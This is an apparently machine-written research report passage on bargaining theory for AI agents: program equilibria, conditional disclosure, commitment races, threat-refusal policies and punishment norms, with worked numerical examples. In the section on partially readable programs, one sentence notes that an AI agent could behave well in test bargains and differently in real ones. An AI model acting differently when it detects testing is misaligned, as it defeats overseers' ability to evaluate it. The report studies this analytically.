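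Equilibrium outcomes can also be wasteful for both sides. Suppose each driver in Chicken submits a program that goes straight with probability 0.3 against a copy of itself and always goes straight against any other program. The cars crash 9% of the time and each driver averages −0.9, but a driver who submitted a different program would get at most −1. So two agents that read each other perfectly can remain in a destructive equilibrium. The blackmail case also has more than one program equilibrium. In one the target pays the 40, and in another it refuses and the threatener leaves it alone.

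### Programs that don't need an exact match

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". One extra blank line in either program would end the cooperation, and two developers working separately would probably not write identical text. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does rather than to its exact text.

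*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, provided its proof system proves only true statements.

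Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. The result relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that a certain statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If it had a short enough proof, DupocBot would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. The proof system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.

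The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot is the mirror image of DupocBot and cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The symmetry between the programs forces them to take opposite actions, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because no program can exploit it.

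Another approach is for a program to simulate its opponent. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. This takes about 20 steps on average if ε is 5%. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. In the disk-space game, an opponent that always refuses averages 1.2 against such a program, when it could have had 3 by cooperating.

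Programs that simulate each other don't need identical code, but Cooper and colleagues find that the simplest versions can't enforce every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, even with two players. With three players, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the process may never end.

All of this assumes that each agent can read the other's program in full. Duclaux and colleagues also consider agents that can observe only part of each other's programs. If each player can always find a replacement program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, and players don't choose at random, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, where players can't read programs. Tests of an AI agent can have the same weakness, because the agent can behave well in every test bargain and differently in a real one. Testing therefore deters bad behaviour only if the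 agent can't tell test bargains from real ones.

### Disclosing secrets on conditions

Two sides that could safely reveal what they know might avoid some of the wars that private information causes. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which ordinary disclosure fails. Two countries dispute a territory, and Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2 is strong or weak. Country 1 makes one offer, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight.

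For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.3 if weak, so war is worth 0.7 to it if strong and 0.2 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that Country 2 is strong. Offering 0.7 would always secure peace and leave Country 1 with 0.3. If it offers 0.2 instead, a weak Country 2 accepts, leaving Country 1 with 0.8, but a strong one fights, leaving Country 1 with 0.1 on average. The expected value of the low offer is 0.59, so Country 1 makes it, and there is a 30% chance of war.

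A strong Country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn the location of a weak point in its defences. Country 1 knows that the weak point is in one of two places. It wouldn't attack either place without knowing which is weak, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong one than it would gain by hitting the right one. If it learned the location, it would attack there. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, even though this means war.

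DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a device that determines what that side discloses and how it acts, depending on the other side's device. Country 2 can then choose to admit inspectors only if Country 1 has already committed to a particular settlement and to not exploiting the weak point. Consider a settlement that gives Country 2 a share of 0.8 when it is strong and 0.2 when it is weak. When Country 2 is strong, both countries do better by 0.1 than they would in a war, and a weak Country 2 does as well as before.

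They prove a folk theorem for these devices, showing that players can sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least what the others could hold it to, given its private information. If one player submits a different device, the others share their private information with each other but not with the deviator, and punish the deviator. This allows deals that would fail if the players could only state their private information, because some would gain by lying. For example, a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to themselves sometimes miss a sale that would have benefited both.

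The devices in this theorem recognise only particular other devices, so they are as brittle as Tennenholtz's programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also build a version from programs that simulate each other. These programs sometimes disclose and cooperate unconditionally so that the chain of simulations ends. A deviator can exploit this, but if the programs do it 1% of the time, deviating gains at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

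An agent that shows its code may reveal its secrets along with its strategy. One remedy is to put copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other fully. The copies then report only what the agents' devices have agreed to release, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no existing AI system or human institution is this transparent, and they present the model as an upper bound on what agents could achieve without a trusted third party. Even with this much transparency, the agents need to aim for the same settlement.

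### When highly capable agents would still fight

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) introduces a series of essays on conflict between AGIs, hypothetical AI systems with broad abilities at or above human level. In one of these essays, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why such systems would ever choose an outcome that all of them liked less than some alternative.

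Greater ability should help AGIs overcome two of the familiar causes of war, private information and the inability to promise peace. They could inspect copies of each other, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to keep their treaty. If two countries both claimed an indivisible holy site, they could draw lots for it, provided both had bound themselves beforehand to accept the result.

Clifton gives several reasons why AGIs might fail to use these remedies. An agent could take so long to make itself readable that it falls behind its rivals. Agents might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or understand how other agents work. Some obstacles may be permanent, since an agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that only a resource-intensive simulation, rather than a simple disclosure, could reveal it.

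Even with perfect disclosure and credibility, two agents may make incompatible demands, because each may commit before it knows what the other has committed to. A fallback procedure for settling clashes would help, and Clifton points to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave them all better off however they would otherwise have bargained.

Partial progress towards credible commitment could do harm. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. In the blackmail case, suppose that 30% of targets always refuse and the rest pay only if they think the threatener is more than 40% likely to carry out the harm. A threatener whose commitments hold 30% of the time collects from nobody, so it makes no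 threats. If its commitments hold half the time, 70% of targets pay and threatening becomes profitable. The threatener then harms half of those who refuse, with a total loss of 110 each time. The average loss rises from zero to 16.5 per attempt, and it would be 33 if the commitments always held.

### The race to commit first

Agents that can bind themselves at will also have to decide when to do it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in and not retaliate. Because it treats the other side's commitment as fixed, it will also give in to a credible threat unless it worries enough about its reputation. Between two such agents, the one that commits first has a large advantage.

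Committing "first" means committing before learning what the other agent has committed to; clock time matters only indirectly. An agent adapts to the commitments it knows about when it decides. It may therefore commit before reading the other agent's program, hoping that the other will read its program and adapt to it.

Thinking before committing can put an agent at a disadvantage, just as looking can. An agent that works out what others are likely to do may find that they have already committed and that its best reply is to yield. Thinking for longer would help it choose a better commitment, but by then it might be too late to influence anyone. Kokotajlo argues that agents will therefore commit much sooner than would otherwise be wise. As a group, they would do better if they all learned more before anyone committed, but each agent gains by committing early.

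This can lead to disaster even if the agents only want to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different definitions of fairness. One uses Nash's solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

Suppose two AGIs have 100 units to divide, and the first can use all 100 while the second can use only 50. Nash's solution gives each of them 50, which maximises the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of what it could use, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each AGI has adopted the rule that favours it, the first demands about 67 and the second demands 50, for a total of about 117. Each regards the other's demand as bullying and has bound itself to punish it.

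Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that they may not be as rare among AI agents. An AI agent could bind itself by altering its own code, others would find its commitments easier to believe, and some AI agents would be hard to retaliate against. A powerful agent might also care little about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet others that would take advantage of weakness. These arguments are informal, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is large. The race depends on each agent expecting the other to yield, and some critics reply that a rational agent would ignore a commitment made to exploit it.

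### How delay causes clashes

An example made up for this report shows why it matters how quickly news of a commitment arrives. Two agents have a resource to divide. Each plans to lock in a demand for 60% of it at a random moment within some window of time, with every moment equally likely. An agent that learns of the other's commitment before making its own accepts the remaining 40%. But the news takes one tenth of the window to arrive, so if both lock in within that time of each other, neither has heard of the other's commitment and both get nothing.

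The chance of a clash is 19%. The two locking times can be plotted as a point in a square whose sides are one window long. The agents avoid a clash if the times differ by more than the lag L, measured as a fraction of the window. The points that meet this condition form two right triangles in opposite corners, with legs of length 1 − L and a combined area of (1 − L)². The chance of a clash is therefore 1 − (1 − L)², which is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 when L = 0.1.

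| Lag as a fraction of the window | Chance of a clash | Average share for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 2% | 49% |
| 1/10 | 19% | 40.5% |
| 1/4 | 44% | 28% |
| 1/2 | 75% | 12.5% |

Both agents are willing to yield, and they clash only because of the lag. At a lag of one tenth of the window, each gets on average barely more than the 40% it could have had by letting the other go first. If the lag is longer than about 0.106 of the window, each gets less than 40% on average.

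Random timing is a generous assumption, because each agent would do better by committing earlier. If one agent commits as soon as the window opens while the other still picks a random moment, they clash only 10% of the time, and the early agent averages 54%. The other agent has the same reason to commit early. If both pick random moments in the first fifth of the window, the lag is half of that period, and the chance of a clash rises to 75%. If both commit at the very start, they always clash. Faster communication therefore reduces clashes only if the agents don't speed up their decisions by as much.

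### Choosing what to see

In the lag example, the agents can't control what they learn or how they commit. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lets agents control both. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, will bargain over a resource. The model divides the process at time T, the first moment when both know which single program each has committed to.

After T, the agents bargain through their programs. Each credibly reports its demands and what it will do if talks fail, which might be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource accordingly. If they lock in incompatible demands, each does what it said it would. The programs can be conditional. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if offered less.

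Before T, each agent can commit to restrictions on the program it will use and try to tell the other agent, perhaps with a delay. It can also open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, such as a server that both trust. Finally, it can prepare by thinking further or developing better ways to commit.

An agent in this model can commit partially, by ruling out some programs early and choosing among the rest once it knows more. For example, it can hand its remaining decisions to a successor with particular goals, or its developer can write a norm of impartial bargaining into a public document that governs its behaviour. This eases the conflict between committing early and thinking for longer, though the restrictions may still turn out to be a mistake.

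An agent may also want to close the channel through which it hears of the other's commitments. Suppose Alice intends to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob might lock in a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects her to hear of it and yield. If she visibly stops listening, he has no reason to lock it in. Schelling's bargainer who can't receive messages also benefits this way. But as DiGiovanni points out, Bob may close his channel too. In the lag example, closing both channels would be equivalent to a lag as long as the whole window, so a clash would be certain.

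The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither agent has private information and that only two agents meet at a time, so reputation plays no part. It also leaves out choices made by the agents' developers. But the agents don't have to commit at the same moment, have fixed abilities or share a theory of how to make decisions.

### Why the model doesn't assume equilibrium

DiGiovanni also doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. Tennenholtz's theorem identifies the pairs of programs that would be stable, but two agents might never arrive at one. In a companion essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni examines three ways Alice and Bob might make sure their demands are compatible, and argues that each can fail.

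Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own, but her program may be able to detect whether he did. If he did, he probably meant to adapt to her demands, so her program does better by demanding more. Bob can foresee this. Suppose he would get 30% if he looked. If he instead locks in a demand for half without looking, he gets 50% unless their demands clash, in which case he gets nothing. He does better on average without looking if he thinks the chance of a clash is below 40%. At 25%, he expects 37.5%. If he especially feared conflict, he might still look.

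Bob could instead choose his program without looking at Alice's, but write it to lower its demand if their demands would otherwise clash. This has the same problem, because Alice's program can demand more from any program that gives way. Bob may therefore prefer a program that won't give way.

Lastly, Alice and Bob might reason so alike that each can treat its own choice as determining the other's. If both believed this, both could make a fair demand. But agents that accept the same theory of rational choice may still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. DiGiovanni expects that only agents that are also alike in these ways could predict each other accurately.

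DiGiovanni argues that even capable agents may not be able to predict each other reliably from past behaviour. Bob's earlier choices depended on what he then believed about others, probably in situations where less was at stake, so Alice can't be sure how far they apply to a new and more dangerous bargain. More information would help, but an agent can lose by gathering it. Theorists who drop the assumption of equilibrium also lose its definite predictions, and have to ask which beliefs such agents would plausibly hold about each other. DiGiovanni claims only that nothing guarantees compatible demands, and we can't infer from the argument how often agents would clash.

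### Commitments made by contract

Agents that can't read each other's programs can still make conditional commitments through contracts. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* observes that a legal contract is a conditional commitment, because each party binds itself to honour it if the other does too. A *smart contract* is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds money and pays it out automatically when certain conditions are met.

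The condition matters, as the game of Chicken shows. Suppose each driver can sign a contract to pay the other 20 for swerving. A driver who signs would rather crash and lose 10 than swerve and pay 20. If only one signs and the other sees it, the other swerves and loses 1. If both sign before either has seen the other's contract, both go straight and lose 10 each. Both would have done better if neither had signed and both had swerved. Now suppose the contract instead makes a driver pay 20 for going straight, and takes effect only if both sign it. Once both have signed, each does better to swerve, and neither loses anything.

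Such contracts can harm people who aren't party to them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. Suppose two shops both charge 10 and one cuts its price to 9. The other shop's promise automatically gives its customers the lower price, so the cut attracts nobody and the shop that made it earns 1 less on every sale. Each seller then does best to charge the monopoly price, whatever the others do, and customers pay more than they would in a price war.

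## Theory: whether refusing threats stops them being made

The blackmailer in the opening example profits from its deposit because the target loses less by paying than by refusing. If the blackmailer knew that this target would refuse anyway, it would leave the target alone, because the deposit would only commit it to losing 10 for nothing. A target might therefore protect itself by becoming an agent that refuses threats, even those it fully expects the other side to carry out.

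The philosopher Derek Parfit explored this idea in 1984 with a story about two people on a desert island. One has a bomb that could blow up the island and always carries out his threats, so he can make the other work as his slave. The slave can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, provided the master can see that he has changed. Parfit then imagines that the master forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational for the slave to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational for him to ignore this one.

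Refusal deters a threatener only if the threatener can predict it. If the blackmailer can't tell one target from another, it threatens them all as long as more than a fifth of them pay. A target that refuses loses 100 instead of the 40 it would lose by paying, and the benefit goes to other targets, since each refusal makes blackmail slightly less profitable. Governments that won't pay ransoms accept losses of this kind.

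### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

Theories of rational choice differ on what the slave should do once the master has made the threat. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by its effects. Refusing would cause an explosion, so the slave should hand over the coconut. Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it was in. *Functional decision theory* usually leads to similar choices for a different reason. It treats an agent as choosing what its decision procedure will output wherever anyone runs or predicts it, including in the forecast a threatener makes before deciding whether to threaten.

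The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it expects the player to take the second box alone. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since their contents are already fixed. An updateless or functional decision theorist takes only the second. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking only the second box yields $1,000,000a on average, and taking both yields $1,000,000(1 − a) + $1,000. Players who take only the second box therefore earn more on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

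Refusing blackmail is the better policy only if the blackmailer predicts the target's response accurately enough. Suppose a target loses 40 if it pays and 100 if the threat is carried out, and the blackmailer makes the threat only if it expects the target to pay. If its forecasts are right with probability a, a target that always pays loses 40a on average. A target that always refuses is threatened only when the blackmailer misjudges it, so it loses 100(1 − a) on average. Refusing is therefore better if a is above about 71%. At 90% accuracy, refusers lose 10 on average and payers lose 36. At 60%, refusers lose 40 and payers lose 24, so even an updateless agent would do better to pay.

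An agent that follows causal decision theory can avoid paying blackmail if it foresees the threat and binds itself to refuse. The theory recommends this because the commitment will cause the blackmailer to stay away. Anthony DiGiovanni makes this point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). Decision theories differ on what to do when the threat arrives before the target has bound itself.

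### Giving in most of the time

Outright refusal leads to large losses if somebody makes the demand anyway. In the Ultimatum Game, for example, one player proposes how to divide 100 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks 50 each is fair and rejects any offer below that. A proposer that knows this can't do better than offer 50. But if the proposer demands 60 anyway, both get nothing.

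The responder can deter that demand without always rejecting it. If it accepts with probability a, the proposer gets 60a on average, which is less than 50 as long as a is below 5/6, or about 83%. In general, the responder accepts a demand for d with a probability just under 50/d:

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | always | 50 | 50 |
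| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | 50 | 21 |
| 80 | 63% | 50 | 13 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 6 |

Because the responder accepts slightly less often than these limits, the proposer averages slightly less than 50 from any unfair demand. If the proposer demands 60 anyway, the responder averages 33, compared with 40 if it always accepted and nothing if it always refused, and about a sixth of the total is wasted on average. The responder could also deter unfair demands by accepting an offer of 40 only 40% of the time, but that would waste far more than necessary.

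DiGiovanni calls this approach the "Fair Policy" and names the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among its advocates. The rejections remove the reward for demanding too much and aren't meant as revenge. Because the responder still accepts most slightly unfair offers, two agents with somewhat different ideas of fairness can usually make a deal.

The policy gives in less often when the threatener would lose less by carrying out the threat, and when that loss is small, the policy is barely milder than outright refusal. In the game of Chicken from the first section, a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel gains 1 if the other swerves and loses 10 in a crash. If the fair result is 0 for each, the other driver can swerve almost 91% of the time and still make the trick unprofitable. In the blackmail case, the threatener gains 40 from a payment and loses only 10 by carrying out the threat, so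 the target has to pay less than 20% of the time. If the threatener makes the threat anyway, the target loses about 88 on average, more than twice what it would lose by paying.

The policy also works only if rejection is final. Suppose a proposer demands 90 and, if rejected, offers an even split, which the responder always accepts. The proposer collects 90 in five cases out of nine and 50 in the rest, for an average of about 72. To remove the incentive, the responder would have to reject the opening demand every time or refuse to reopen talks. But refusing to reopen talks could shut out better offers made for innocent reasons, such as the proposer having learned that the goods are worth more than it thought.

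### When the demander has already bound itself

A proposer that knows the responder's policy has no reason to demand 60. DiGiovanni objects that the proposer may have committed to that demand before learning the policy, when it expected a more compliant responder. A commitment can be the best choice given what an agent believes at the time and still leave it worse off.

Suppose a share y of targets always accept a demand for 60, and the rest resist by refusing it with probability 0.2. Demanding 60 then earns an average of 60 × (y + 0.8(1 − y)), or 48 + 12y. This beats the 50 from a fair demand whenever the demander believes y is more than one sixth. A demander that believes y is a quarter expects 51, so it commits itself to demanding 60. If it then meets a resister, talks fail a fifth of the time, and the demander averages 48 and the resister 32. Both would have done better with an even split,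 but the demander can no longer offer one because of its commitment.

The demander can gain by asking for more than 60. If resisters accept a demand for d with probability 50/d, the demander gets 50 on average from each resister whatever it demands, but d from each target that always yields. Larger demands are therefore always better for it. If it expects a quarter of targets to always yield, it would average about 62 by demanding 99, and its talks with resisters would fail about half the time.

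Resisters could try to make up for the yielders by refusing more often. To deter a demand for 60, they could accept it at most 78% of the time if the demander believes a quarter of targets yield, and at most 67% of the time if it believes half do. If it believes more than five sixths yield, resisters can't deter the demand even by always refusing. They would also need to know what the demander believed when it committed itself, and the demander would need to have anticipated their response.

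Each side can fix its policy without looking at the other's and expect the other to adapt, as in the race to commit first.

Making both agents updateless doesn't remove the problem. If each ignores what it learns about the other's demand, they are effectively playing Chicken without seeing each other. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver should go straight if it believes beforehand that the other is more than 90% likely to swerve, so two drivers who are each 95% sure the other will swerve will crash. Soto makes the same point in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) about agents that start with different beliefs. Each chooses the policy that looks best by its own beliefs, and these policies can clash just as two ideas of fairness can.

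Yudkowsky thinks that only agents that respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent get into races to commit first. A target following the mixed policy accepts a demand for 60 with the same probability no matter when the demander committed, so the demander gains nothing from it by committing earlier. His view is correct about this target, but a demander that chooses early has to consider all the targets it might meet.

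DiGiovanni reads part of Yudkowsky's case as an analogy with the Prisoner's Dilemma. If clever agents can find a way to cooperate there, they can presumably find one in the Ultimatum Game too. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and they need only a way to make their cooperation conditional on the other's. In the Ultimatum Game, each player prefers a different deal. Greater ability helps agents find ways to reach an outcome they already agree on, but it doesn't obviously help them agree on one.

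The two camps were still arguing in 2026. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* proposed work on safe Pareto improvements, which don't require agents to agree on what is fair. A defender of the mixed policy objected that smart agents would solve the problem without them. DiGiovanni replied that threatening an agent known to follow the policy may be irrational, but that the threatener might have committed itself while expecting a different policy. Neither side had data on how often that would happen, and they disagree largely about what capable agents would believe about each other before they meet.

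In the 2023 essay, DiGiovanni writes that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. He claims this isn't guaranteed, since an agent with unusual values might care little about what it would lose in a fight and a great deal about winning.

Agents may also bind themselves before they have thought of the mixed policy. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she couldn't bind herself to it. He adds that he once resolved to be updateless and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to that resolution.

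### Who decides what is fair

The mixed policy needs a figure for the fair share, and agents may disagree about it. In Kokotajlo's example from the last section, two AI systems go to war because the first thinks it should get 67 of the 100 units and the second thinks they should get 50 each. Under the mixed policy, the second would accept a demand for 67 just under 75% of the time. If the second instead proposed 50 for itself, the first would accept just under 67% of the time, because it thinks the second's fair share is 33. The policy replaces certain war with a failure rate of a quarter to a third, which is a large improvement but still a bad result if failure means war.

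Agents could try to reduce these failures by learning from them, but an agent that revises its idea of fairness after each rejection can be exploited by anyone who keeps rejecting its offers, while one that never revises it will keep losing deals over honest disagreements. People who deal with one another repeatedly may come to share a standard of fairness, but two agents that meet only once don't get that chance.

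Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a way for agents to compromise without rewarding greed. Each begins with the outcome it considers fair, such as 100 each. If the other won't agree, it offers outcomes that are increasingly unfair to itself and also slightly worse for the other, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The other agent does the same. Unless one of them has a badly skewed idea of fairness, Yudkowsky wrote, "you should be able to meet somewhere in the middle". Both lose a little by disagreeing, but neither gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

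DiGiovanni accepts that this procedure works if both agents join it, but gives an example of an agent that wouldn't. An AI called Clippy is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down rather than fight. If Clippy joins, Friendly no longer has to fear a fight and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy joins, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out. That is harder than checking an ordinary promise, because the situation never arises.

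Fairness might not be a problem if all capable agents eventually bargained the same way. DiGiovanni doubts they will, because the best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet. An agent that has mostly dealt with others that give in will learn different habits from one that has mostly dealt with others that resist, and both may have learned correctly from their experience.

### Telling a threat from a fact

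A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car should swerve, because the boulder's path doesn't depend on what drivers do and refusing to swerve would deter nothing. But giving way in such cases gives a threatener a reason to make its own actions just as unresponsive. It can send a representative who has no authority to negotiate, as companies do when they put customers through to staff who can't issue a refund, or set up a machine that nobody can switch off.

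Defenders of refusal reply that a target should ask why the obstacle exists. If someone built it because they expected targets to give in, the target should treat it as a threat, however mechanical it now looks. Otherwise, the target should take the obstacle as given and choose the best available option. This advice is sound when the target can find out why the obstacle exists, but it may have to guess.

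Suppose a target keeps meeting devices that will cost it 100 unless it pays 40. Some are accidents and would exist whatever the target did. Others are built only if the target is known to pay, and the target can't tell the two kinds apart. Paying costs 40 for every device, while refusing costs 100 for each accident, since nobody then builds the other kind. Refusing is cheaper only if paying would attract more than one and a half extra devices for every accident.

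A threatener might also build a successor that threatens everyone without considering how they will respond. If targets can trace the successor to its maker and see why the maker built it, they can treat the two as one agent, and the maker gains nothing. But the maker can hide its role. Given the payoffs in the blackmail case, the successor makes a profit if more than a fifth of targets pay, so the maker can gain even if most targets see through the disguise. A maker that is too optimistic may build a successor that makes no profit, but the successor will still do harm because it keeps punishing those who refuse.

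### When the other side's payoffs are unknown

The target also needs to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If a payment brings the threatener g and carrying out the threat costs it c, threats are unprofitable on average only if the target pays with a probability below c/(g + c). With g = 40 and c = 10, the limit is 20%. If the true cost is 2, the limit is just under 5%, and a target that still pays 20% of the time gives the threatener an average profit of 6.4 per attempt.

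A target that does not know the threatener's payoffs can refuse every threat. A target with partial information about them can instead give in so rarely that the threat would be unprofitable on any plausible estimate. Both approaches protect against underestimating the threatener's gains, but they result in more threats being carried out.

No probability of refusal deters an agent that wants to punish. A threatener with the retributive preference described in the first section gains 40 if the target pays and a net 5 if the target refuses and is punished. Because the threatener gains either way, a target's reputation for refusing does not deter it. A mortgage lender that would gain by repossessing is in the same position, so a borrower who ignores its letter on principle loses the house.

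### How much depends on an agent's decision theory

A policy of refusal might spread if agents that follow updateless or functional theories prospered more than others. DiGiovanni finds no clear pressure in that direction. A causal decision theorist can get many of the same benefits by binding itself in advance whenever others will see the commitment and respond to it. The theories still differ when nobody sees the commitment in time, but an agent that sticks to its policy then may simply be worse off. He also cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Under certain assumptions, one family of these methods can converge only to policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as a causal decision theorist would.

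The updateless and functional theories don't straightforwardly deliver the mixed policy either. The arithmetic behind the policy is simple, but stating such a theory precisely enough to derive the policy from it remains an open problem. An agent could also follow the policy as a plain rule, with no particular theory behind it. A threatener's decision depends on whether the agent will stick to the rule under pressure, and whether the threatener can see this before making its own commitment.

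An AI agent trained to give in to any credible threat would invite threats from everyone who learned of this. An agent trained only on the mixed policy would still sometimes fight with any opponent that had committed too early or had a different idea of fairness. DiGiovanni says he would advise against, for example, training an agent on the Fair Policy "with no other robustness measures".

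## Theory: punishment between agents with different norms, and agents that value punishment

Agents that meet only once can do little more than accept or refuse each other's demands. Agents that keep dealing with each other can also punish behavior they dislike in later meetings, and many informal rules survive this way. Suppose the two programmers in the disk-space game play every day, and each shares until the other refuses, then refuses every day after that. A programmer who refuses today gets 5 instead of 3, but gets 1 instead of 3 on every later day. If the chance of playing again the next day is always above one half, a programmer who refuses loses more on average than they gain.

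Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. It deters cheating, but a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. If one programmer wrongly believes on 2% of days that the other has refused, cooperation lasts about 50 days on average. A milder rule is to refuse for two days and then go back to sharing. A cheater then gains 2 and loses 4, which still deters cheating if the programmers are fairly sure to meet again. Under this rule, mistakes spoil only about 4% of days.

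### How punishment can hold up a useless norm

In a larger group, refusing to cooperate with someone who breaks a norm also hurts bystanders, so members may punish the offender directly. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that such punishment can sustain a norm whether or not the norm does any good.

Suppose ten agents have a norm that each must burn 5 units of fuel every day. The fires help nobody. If one agent stops, the other nine each impose a loss of 1 unit on it, so it saves 5 units and loses 9. Everyone therefore obeys, and the group wastes 50 units a day.

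This assumes that the nine are willing to punish. If punishing lowers each one's payoff by 0.5, each would rather leave it to the other eight. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe this as the general weakness of explaining cooperation by punishment. Those who punish benefit the whole group, and members who cooperate but never punish get that benefit without the loss in payoff.

The group can close this gap by treating a failure to punish as a violation too. An agent that doesn't punish then saves 0.5 and loses 9. The same rule applies to an agent that lets a non-punisher off, and so on at every further level. While everyone obeys, nobody has to punish, so agents give up only the fuel. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) uses a similar asymmetry to explain how people's willingness to punish at a loss to themselves could persist in large groups. A cooperator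 gives something up every time it cooperates, whereas a punisher does so only when somebody misbehaves. If one agent forgets its fire once in a hundred days, punishing it takes an average of 0.005 a day from each of the others.

The fuel norm is a destructive equilibrium that no agent can profitably leave by itself, though a group of six could. If six agents stop burning fuel and stop punishing, the remaining four can take only 4 a day from each of them, which is less than the 5 each was burning. Each of the four would then be spending 5 a day on fuel and 3 on punishing the six, but would lose only 3 to the other three if it gave up too, so the norm would collapse. If only five left, each would lose 5 a day to punishment, the same as it had been burning. It is hard for an agent to find out whether five others would join it, especially if suggesting it counts as a violation.

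### When two norms meet

The ten agents in the fuel example all agree on what the norm is. Suppose instead that two farmers share a canal, and that keeping it open is worth 4 to each of them per season. The farmer with the large farm thinks each should take water in proportion to land, while the one with the small farm thinks each should take half. Each takes what their own norm allows, thinks the other is taking too much, and punishes the other by shutting their gate for a few days. Shutting a gate lowers the payoff of the farmer who does it by 1 and the other's by 3. Each farmer ends the season with 4 − 1 − 3 = 0, which is no better than having no canal, even though both have maintained it and obeyed what they regard as the rules.

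Neither farmer thinks of itself as the aggressor. By the large farmer's norm, the small farmer stole water, and shutting the gate was the penalty. The large farmer believes it took only its due, so it sees the small farmer's shutting its gate in turn as a new offence that also deserves a penalty. The small farmer sees the same events with the roles reversed. Even if they agreed on who took how much water and who shut which gate when, they would still disagree about which acts were violations.

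In any one season a farmer would do better by leaving the other's gate open, which saves 1. A farmer who goes on punishing does so in the hope that the other will give in. If the other's compliance would be worth an extra 2 per season for ten seasons, giving up 1 to punish is worthwhile as long as it has more than a 5% chance of making the other comply. Both farmers can go on believing for years that the chance is that high. Each also has some reason to seem more stubborn than they are, as in Abreu and Gul's model, where negotiators imitate obstinate ones.

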